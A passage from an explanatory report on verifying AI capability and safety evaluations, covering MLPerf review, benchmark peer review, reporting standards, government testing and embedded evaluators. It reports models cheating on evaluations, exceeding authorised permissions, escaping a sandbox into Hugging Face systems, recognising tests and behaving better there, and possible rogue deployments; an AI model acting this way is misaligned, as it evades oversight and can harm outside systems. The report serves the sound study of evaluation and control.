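The agreed target also helps settle arguments. If one company says another skipped part of the task, the committee can compare the code with the reference, and an auditor can run it again. Outsiders can also repeat some results. AMD's *Posts tagged MLPerf* includes a September 2026 guide to reproducing the company's latest inference results with public model weights and ready-made software. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies that run an MLPerf test without submitting to review to disclose that the result is unverified. Buyers can therefore distinguish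 a self-attested score from a reviewed one, which readers of a system card often can't do.

The review doesn't stop companies from choosing which results to submit. Koparkar's *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (2026), on Nvidia's blog, announced that the company had won every training test in the November 2026 round, but every other entrant had submitted no results for at least one of them. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026), Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top places after the April 2026 inference round, but they had used different configurations, models and scenarios. These differences can make the results hard to compare even if they are all correct.

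MLPerf also keeps the committee's discussions, votes and specific decisions confidential. This probably makes companies more willing to share their code, but it means outsiders can't count how many errors the review catches.

### Referees at conferences and journals

Academic referees have less material to check than MLPerf's reviewers, and usually less at stake. A guide for editors on JMLR's website describes a typical process for a machine-learning journal, in which authors answer the referees' questions and may revise the manuscript once three reviews are in. Referees read the paper and sometimes look at its code or data, but they rarely rerun the experiments, because doing so can be expensive and the paper often omits settings they would need.

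*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a large study of published benchmarks, gives some idea of what passes peer review. It started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, mostly published between 2020 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model, GPT-4o mini, reduced them to 522. Then 29 experts chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one. The experts answered a fixed set of questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the authors' claims.

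Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model scores 62% on a benchmark of 200 questions and another scores 65%. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points,

so the three-point lead could easily be luck. A referee could work this out from the paper in a minute. The low figure therefore can't be blamed on referees' lack of access to the models.

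Many benchmarks also may not have measured the ability named in their title. About a fifth of the articles didn't define what they were measuring, and 47.8% of the definitions given in the others were contested. For example, two careful researchers could mean different things by "harmlessness" and write different tests for it. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

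Even when a benchmark clearly defines what it measures, its questions may be poorly chosen. In 12.3% of the benchmarks, all the questions came from readily available datasets. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger ones. Other benchmarks unintentionally test a second skill. About 21% require answers in a structured format, which can be difficult in itself.

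All 445 articles had passed peer review at a leading conference. The study can't show how much that review helped, because it couldn't include rejected papers and didn't compare the published papers with earlier drafts. The percentages are also somewhat uncertain, since when two experts separately assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the gaps are too large for this disagreement to account for them. Publication at a good conference therefore doesn't establish that a benchmark measures the right thing.

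### Giving reviewers something to review

System cards don't normally go through conference review. Developers often write up their tests of dangerous capabilities in the style of scientific papers but leave out basic details of the method, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Reporting standards list the details a reviewer needs to judge a test, which makes omissions easier to spot.

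STREAM covers one kind of test, question sets about chemistry and biology that could matter for weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups.

| Subject | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| Threat | Which danger the test concerns, which results would raise or remove concern, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, where the grading criteria came from, who or what did the grading, and how far graders agreed |
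| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to draw out its ability |
| Performance | Typical scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the developer obtained them, or another reference point and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the evidence, what would have changed it, forecasts for future models, time allowed for interpretation before release, and notable disagreements |

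Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer give them to an independent party instead, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, three of STREAM's creators (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports that developers had published in spring 2025, before it existed. The best-documented test in OpenAI's report on o3 earned at least partial credit on 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, compared with 11 of 23 for the best-documented test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for that in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports failed seven of the criteria. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the evidence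 that would have overturned its conclusion.

A test's format can affect whether a newer model appears to have improved. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, using a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had probably stopped distinguishing between strong models. SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommendation when OpenAI reported its results, but OpenAI could have warned readers that the format might hide an improvement.

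Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the virology experts had taken the harder version of their test, but a reader worried about weapons would surely want to see it.

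These grades are old, and the graders thought reporting was becoming more detailed. For instance, Anthropic's September 2026 account of its RNA test gives the number of human participants, their time limit and the scores that would count as notable.

A developer could satisfy STREAM and still have run a bad test, because the standard grades only the reporting. It also says little about the people who did the testing and their relationship with the developer. Audit cards, which Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Audit Cards*, cover this and apply to any subject. An audit card gives six kinds of information:

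- who the evaluators are, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated, for what purpose, and when the findings will go out of date
- how they did it
- what access, computing power, time and money they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can request corrections

Throughout the card, the evaluators should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

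Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside organisations. They gave each report 0 (nothing), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive) on every item, and the average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what they had tested, averaging 1.25, but averaged only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on how evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports had any information on evaluators' selection or pay, and it was mostly about the people who had provided human comparison scores, not the evaluators. Four mentioned peer review or another quality check before publication. None specified when its findings would expire, which is a serious gap because a developer may update a model within weeks.

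A good score on an audit card can be easy to misread, because a report gets full marks for review even if nobody reviewed it, as long as it discloses this and explains why. That is sensible for a measure of openness. Neither audit cards nor STREAM establishes that a report's claims are true, although STREAM's outside statements could help with the details a developer withholds.

### Could AI developers review each other?

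MLPerf and academic review reach the five links in an evaluation claim very differently.

| Link | MLPerf | Conference or journal |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Rivals inspect the code and system description; an auditor can check the machine | Referees read the stated version but can't confirm it |
| Elicitation | Rivals look for forbidden shortcuts; submitters already want the best score | Referees judge the described method |
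| Scoring | Rivals inspect logs and code, and an auditor can rerun tests | Referees can question the scoring method but usually trust the scores |
| Results reported | Companies choose which tests to enter and can withdraw results | Referees can request more experiments but can't see what the authors left out |
| Conclusion | Reviewers confirm a speed; companies choose how to present it | Referees can challenge the reasoning directly, but often let weak claims through |

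The entry on elicitation doesn't show an important difference between chip benchmarks and safety tests. A chipmaker that tunes its system badly gets a worse score and harms only itself, so its rivals can concentrate on checking for cheating. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a low score suits the developer, so rivals would also have to find out whether it could have tried harder. They can't establish that by reading its code and would need to run the model with better elicitation methods.

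Competitors reviewing a developer's results would also need access that the developer has good reason to refuse. MLPerf lets competitors see each other's code before publication. To do the same for a biology test, Anthropic might have to show OpenAI and Google an unreleased model, its best elicitation techniques and questions that could help someone build a weapon. A neutral institute could see this material more safely, as STREAM allows, but it wouldn't have a competitor's commercial motive for finding mistakes.

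Even with full access, a rival might have no rule to cite when objecting to an evaluation. In MLPerf, a reviewer who objects identifies a line of code and the requirement it breaks. When METR argued that a model might hide its motives out of habit, without planning to, METR couldn't cite an agreed standard that Anthropic had violated. Developers could vote on such questions, but the vote would only show what most of them found acceptable.

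Developers would also have worse incentives than the chipmakers. A developer might want to exaggerate problems to delay a competitor's release, or to approve a weak argument that it hopes to use itself. Suppose five developers had to decide whether a survey of 16 employees was enough to rule out automated research. Any of them planning a similar survey for its next model would have a reason to vote yes.

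MLPerf has a milder form of this problem, because the companies that submit results also help to choose the tests. Under its rules, working groups should try their hardest to get opinions from people who aren't submitting. If they still choose a poor test, the main harm is that some customers buy the wrong machines. If AI developers agreed on a lenient safety standard, much of the harm could fall on people who weren't their customers and had no vote on the standard.

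## Independent testing of the model

Competitors and referees can argue about whether a developer tried hard enough to draw out its model's abilities, but an outsider who can run the model can check by trying harder. How much the result proves depends on which test the outsider runs.

### What a second test can refute

In the invented example used earlier, a developer claims that its model scored 12% on a test of dangerous skill, below a threshold of 20%. An evaluator repeats the test with the same questions, model version and settings. A score of 30% would show that the published figure was wrong, or that the developer had left out a setting that matters. A second score of 12% would make a clerical error or a lucky run unlikely, but it wouldn't show that the questions were good, because a flawed question or grading guide would affect both scores in the same way.

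An evaluator can also test the same claim in a different way, such as with a realistic exercise instead of a list of questions. This can overturn the conclusion about whether the model is dangerous, though it can't show that the developer misreported the 12%. One confirmed success refutes a claim that a model can't do something, but even many failures don't prove the claim, since a more skilled evaluator might have succeeded.

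Different tests gave very different impressions of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their permissions when a cybersecurity task was difficult or impossible. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from simulated supply-chain attacks, which involve tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI's 0% may be accurate for the situation it tested, but AISI's finding is strong evidence against the idea that Astra stays within its instructions better than its predecessors in every setting.

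The third option is to use questions the developer has never seen. Published questions may have been in the model's training data, or the developer may have tuned the model to do well on them. New questions of the same kind and difficulty show whether the skill carries over to unfamiliar problems. OpenAI ran a similar test on its own model, Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0% on a version built from flaws of the previous three months. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Familiarity with the old flaws may explain some of the drop. However, the original test gives credit for partial progress, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution, which is harder.

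### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems that were supposed to be unseen. Most are unpublished, and they can take a specialist hours or days. In December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of just over 25%, when other leading models scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. Two days later Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, reported that the released model scored about 10%.

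| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Just over 25% | About 10% |
| Model version | Prerelease | Released |
| Computing budget | "Aggressive" settings inside OpenAI | Epoch's own software and limits |
| Question set | Possibly the 180 problems of November 2024 | The 290 private problems of February 2025 |

The model had changed. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, points out that the December version was a prerelease, and OpenAI described the public version as "tuned for speed", according to Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10*. The computing budget also differed. Candid.Technology reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had said o3 got over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings". Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4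 (v1, old)* adds that OpenAI may have used a more powerful scaffold and a different set of problems. Epoch had no part in the December runs, so it couldn't measure how much each difference contributed. Doing so would take runs that changed one thing at a time.

OpenAI had announced two scores for o3, one at or below 10% and the other at or above 25%, as Epoch's lead mathematician, Glazer, noted in a forum comment. He was "pretty sure" that the public could not get the higher level of performance. Epoch's measurement therefore agreed with OpenAI's lower figure but refuted the natural reading of the headline, that customers would soon have a model able to solve a quarter of these problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a different reasoning benchmark, also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally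 measured*.

A separate problem came to light in January 2025, when it emerged that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set. Epoch was still finishing that set, and OpenAI would see its problems but not the solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known OpenAI was involved. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

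Epoch ran o3 independently of OpenAI in April, but OpenAI could read the solutions to most of the questions. This limits what the test could establish, although it doesn't show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers. If o3 had scored 25% again, sceptics could still have wondered whether the model had seen the answers, and only a test on the holdout set could have resolved that doubt.

The 25% score no longer reflects what the best models can do. Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, didn't exist when OpenAI announced o3. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch fixed or removed 42% of the problems across the benchmark because they contained errors, leaving 338. The 25% and 10% scores came from the uncorrected problems. Epoch has since helped to build a harder test from 68 problems that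 were unsolved as of August 2026. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that Astra scored 3%, the highest of five models tested with the same budget of $300 per problem. Each solution has to be a proof that a computer can check, so there was no answer key for a developer to see.

### Telling a disagreement from noise

Before looking for causes, an evaluator should work out whether chance could explain the gap between two scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger supply of possible questions. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n questions is √(s(1 − s)/n). The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is

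SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂²).

If the difference is more than 1.96 times this figure, luck alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time. For o3, with 180 problems in December and 290 in April, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 180 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 290) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points.

The 15-point gap is about four times the estimated standard error, so luck is a very poor explanation. The two sets probably shared many problems, which would tend to make the true standard error smaller.

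The same method can test a developer's claim about how its model compares with a rival's. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and said its coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and that of Claude Opus 4.8. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports the scores and standard errors below.

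| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Difference | Standard error of difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | +0.5 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (public coding tasks) | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | −11.8 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| PortBench (CAISI's private coding tasks) | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | −19.0 | 6.0 | 3.2 |

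The two models' science scores are too close to tell them apart, but both coding gaps are too large to be explained by chance. On PortBench, which tests translating a program into another language, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 31 points. Z.ai's claim is compatible with GLM-5.2 being behind Opus 4.8. But CAISI also found GLM-5.2 significantly behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and Opus 4.6 is older than both models Z.ai chose for comparison.

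An evaluator who has both models' answers to every question can estimate the gap more precisely. Many of the same questions are usually hard for both models, so comparing them question by question removes some of the noise. Miller's formula for this subtracts 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂ under the square root, where r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. On FrontierScience, a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard error from 4.2 to 3.0, and the five-point gap could still be luck. A correlation of 0.7 would reduce it to 2.3, and the gap would be statistically significant by the usual test. Someone who has only the two published averages can't make this calculation.

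Grouped questions and variation between runs can also make results misleading. Tests often ask several questions about one passage, for example, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Allowing for such groups tripled Miller's standard error on one reading test. A model may also answer the same question differently on another run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) is one of the few works to separate this variation from the luck of which questions are on the test. It found that, when two models answer the same questions, variation between runs typically adds more noise than the choice of questions. This helps evaluators, because running the test several times and averaging the results is usually easier than writing more questions.

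High scores on small tests need particular care. Tier 4 of FrontierMath now has 41 private problems, so Astra's 97.6% means 40 solved, and the 87.8% that OpenAI lists for Claude Fable 5.1 means 36. Astra's ten-point lead is therefore four problems. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable did, the lead could be due to chance, since two equally good models that disagreed on four problems would split them 4–0 one time in eight.

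A statistically significant gap between a developer's figures and an evaluator's still needs an explanation. When CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on mathematics questions without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, the scores were 5–10% lower. An evaluator who didn't know about the prompt could have found such a gap and wrongly accused Z.ai of exaggerating.

### Testing by the British and American governments

AISI has tested leading models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*. CAISI does similar work in the United States, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Ordinary customers do not get this early access, or the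 versions with fewer or no safeguards that developers often give CAISI. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

The UK has also had unusually deep access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received systems at several stages of development, configurations the public can't use, and data about its safety classifiers, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The testers' findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

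The public knows much less about how long these tests last. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum period. In January 2026, a British minister who was asked which companies' models AISI had received before release replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In September, a government spokesperson said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra "only last week", before its public release, but didn't say how many days the testing took.

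Access also depends on the developer's consent. Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 before launching it on 1 September 2026, although similar US organisations received it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing, and it had not explained the decision when ITPro published the article. The UK minister responsible for AI has since defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*.

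Evaluators don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on its own servers. It first reproduced the company's score on GPQA Diamond, which suggested that it had set the model up properly. It then ran tests that it had chosen before seeing any results, including two with non-public questions. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI concluded that V4 performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

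| Test | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Public | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Not public | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench | Not public | 60% | 44% |

CAISI combined such results using a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than V4. On CAISI's scale, this means about three times the odds of success, so Opus 4.6 would solve roughly 76% of tasks that V4 solves half the time.

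One would expect the pattern in the table if DeepSeek had trained its model with the public tests in mind, or had reported the tests that suited it. It could also mean that V4 is good at exam questions and weaker at long practical tasks, since it fell well behind on the public cybersecurity test too. The eight-month figure also depends on CAISI's choice of tests and its equal weighting of five subjects. Looking only at cybersecurity, AISI found that V4 and GLM-5.2 performed similarly to closed models released four to seven months before them. Even so, readers who relied on DeepSeek's figures would have thought the gap with the leading US models was much smaller than either government found.

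### When the outside test is too weak

An independent result can be less accurate than the developer's. The most common reason is probably the elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in an evaluator's set-up and what it can do with the best available methods. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computing power changes how capable an agent appears, how hard a task it can solve and even how fast the field seems to be moving. It also warned that lower-budget tests may understate the risk of cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Epoch also found its limits too low, and in November 2025 it raised its token budget for FrontierMath tenfold because models were increasingly running out of tokens.

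CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, scaffold and token limits. A developer has reason to complain about a low score on an ordinary benchmark like this one and suggest better settings. It has no such reason when the test measures dangerous abilities, because a low score suits it, and an outsider's low score may even seem to confirm the developer's own result.

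Evaluators can reduce the gap by using the developer's set-up, but then their methods are no longer independent. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, another reasoning test, using OpenAI's own scaffold with two changed settings. Fortune (2026) reports that the test's creator, the ARC Prize Foundation, got the same score, but only with a particularly powerful set-up. This supports OpenAI's figure for that set-up, but customers can infer less from it about the results they would get with another.

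Developers also test each other's models, but they have little reason to get the best performance out of a rival's model. OpenAI's launch page for Astra included scores for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fortune saved copies of the page and found that one of those scores fell from 87.8% to 78% within three hours, then rose to 83% by the next day. OpenAI explained other changes, made before publication, by saying that it always verifies results and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal. Readers who saw the page only once could not have known that the score was changing.

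Testers with too little time or access usually produce limited evidence. In their preliminary assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, AISI and CAISI estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. CAISI warned that the estimate was less certain than those for other models, which came from more tasks in more areas of cybersecurity. On a pass-or-fail test with 41 tasks, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

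Evaluators also make plain mistakes. Every tester had used FrontierMath with its errors, including those who repeated a run perfectly. Connection failures can also lower a score. When Epoch tested a preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it marked 21 of 290 problems wrong because the connection kept failing after at least ten retries. The model's published score was 10%, and those 21 problems made up another 7% of the test. Models can also raise their scores by cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 finding in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

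The test environment itself can fail. Over four days in July, AISI ran 122 cybersecurity tests with agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and recorded 19 unauthorised actions, some of which reached real systems. AISI found no resulting harm and tightened its security afterwards, but a developer worried about giving outsiders a model without safeguards can now cite this example.

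### Late tests and different versions

Most outside evaluators see a model only when it is nearly finished, so they can measure what it does but not how it came to do it. A finished model that shows no sign of cheating may have learned in training not to cheat, or only to cheat less visibly. An evaluator with several snapshots from training could look for when the behaviour changed. Testing this late also cannot prevent harm the model has already done inside the company, where staff may have used it for months. If the evaluator finds a serious problem a week before launch, the developer has to choose between a quick patch and an expensive delay. Evaluators working inside the company with access like an employee's could start earlier.

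Even a late version of a model may differ from the one people will use. The public version of o3 was weaker than the one that produced the headline result, which disappointed customers but didn't make them less safe. It is more dangerous when a developer improves a model, or loosens its safeguards, after the evaluators have finished. Small differences are routine. OpenAI notes that its test results may differ slightly from what ChatGPT users get, because the system prompt and tools are different.

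A good evaluator chooses the version of a model that suits the question. CAISI turned off the filters around GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's models to measure the most they could do, but used the publicly available configurations to measure how well the safeguards worked. For GLM-5.2, it tested a compressed copy, which takes less computing power than the full model, because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the compression hadn't made the model much worse. But CAISI ran the model on its own servers, and warned that tests through Z.ai's service might give different results, especially for safeguards.

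### Models that recognise tests

All of these problems have a remedy in principle, such as a bigger budget or an earlier start. Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with, because testing a model may change the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

Test environments contain many clues that an agent can use to work out that it is being evaluated. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The experiment doesn't show that the agent behaved any differently as a result of what it had worked out.

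METR had doubts about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, published a month earlier, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested. Anthropic relied heavily on invented scenarios, including honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe. The company argued that it largely avoided the risks to this evidence by generating new scenarios for each run. METR replied that it expects models to recognise such scenarios as artificial anyway. Unseen questions work well against memorised answers, but they don't solve this problem because a new scenario can still look like a test.

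Evaluators often check a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, but this is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps. One of many possible explanations for the difference between OpenAI's 0% result for unauthorised actions and AISI's less favourable result is that Astra recognised one of the tests more easily, but neither result is enough to establish this.

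If a model does its best in tests of ability, recognising that it is being tested does not distort the results. Recognition matters when the model might hold back, or when the tests are meant to predict how it will behave. Suppose a model would misbehave in 4% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its rate of misbehaviour in tests is then 0.4%, so a developer that runs 200 tests has about a 45% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model never recognised a test, the chance would be about 1 in 3,500.

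The developer could then report honestly that it found nothing. Peer reviewers could read all 200 transcripts and find nothing either, and an outside evaluator who ran 200 more tests of similar realism would again have about a 45% chance of finding nothing. The second and third favourable reports should add much less confidence than they seem to, because all three rely on tests of similar realism and can miss the same behaviour. Records of how the model behaves in real work are better evidence on this point, because the model is not being tested. If only the developer's staff can use the model, the developer holds those records.

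## Evaluators working inside the company

Records of real work inside a company are also the main evidence on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. If AI systems help to build better AI systems, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Testing a finished model can't measure this speedup. A model may do well on research tasks but save little time because its users are waiting for training runs, or it may do only moderately well but remove the step that was delaying everyone. Public launches are also a poor guide to when progress happened, because the company's best model may be available only to its staff.

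Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate from outside the company how much coding agents had increased researchers' output (Kwa, 2026). Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as older code, applied standard economic models, and found in all of them that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. For example, if AI-written code takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase is only fourfold, and outsiders can't tell from the published total whether it does. METR (2026) had also judged in May that Anthropic's survey of 16 employees provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

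Outsiders also struggle to judge the dangers of a developer's internal use of AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, points out that these dangers depend on which tasks a company gives its models, what permissions they have and how it monitors them. A developer could build a copy of its systems for remote evaluators, but the evaluators would struggle to confirm that it matched the original, and it would soon be out of date. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

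### Access promised and access given

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get nearly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and records. Companies moved towards this in steps during 2026. For the pilot behind its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, along with non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which non-public facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made one highly robust against security measures.

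The pilot gave METR more editorial freedom than earlier arrangements, but any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then left after reading a harsh private report, the public report would have looked the same. METR also disclosed that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

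Also in March, a METR employee spent three weeks on site at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. It uncovered several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI agreed to extend the work from two days to six when the investigators had more questions. The investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

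Anthropic and OpenAI then made much larger promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to hosting an outside team with ongoing access, including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-like access on 12 September. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories, according to Anthropic, pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is weaker because a company could partner with an evaluator without letting it see anything internal.

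Nobody had settled what employee-like access meant in practice. On 18 September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. The same day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have the same access as a company's own senior risk assessors, candid one-on-one conversations with staff, and unfiltered communication with the company's board.

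On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their findings.

OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It promised them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", as each evaluation requires. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access". METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make safety improvements, but it also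 plans to publish findings.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the pledge. The wording supports him, since an employee on a comparable team would not normally need a separate agreement for each training run. However, OpenAI calls this a first phase, so access could still widen.

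It is harder to judge how well Anthropic has kept its promise, because the new arrangement has barely begun. METR's most substantial published work inside the company so far, a study of how fast Anthropic's research is moving, started two months before the October announcement and ended two weeks after it.

### Measuring the pace of research at Anthropic

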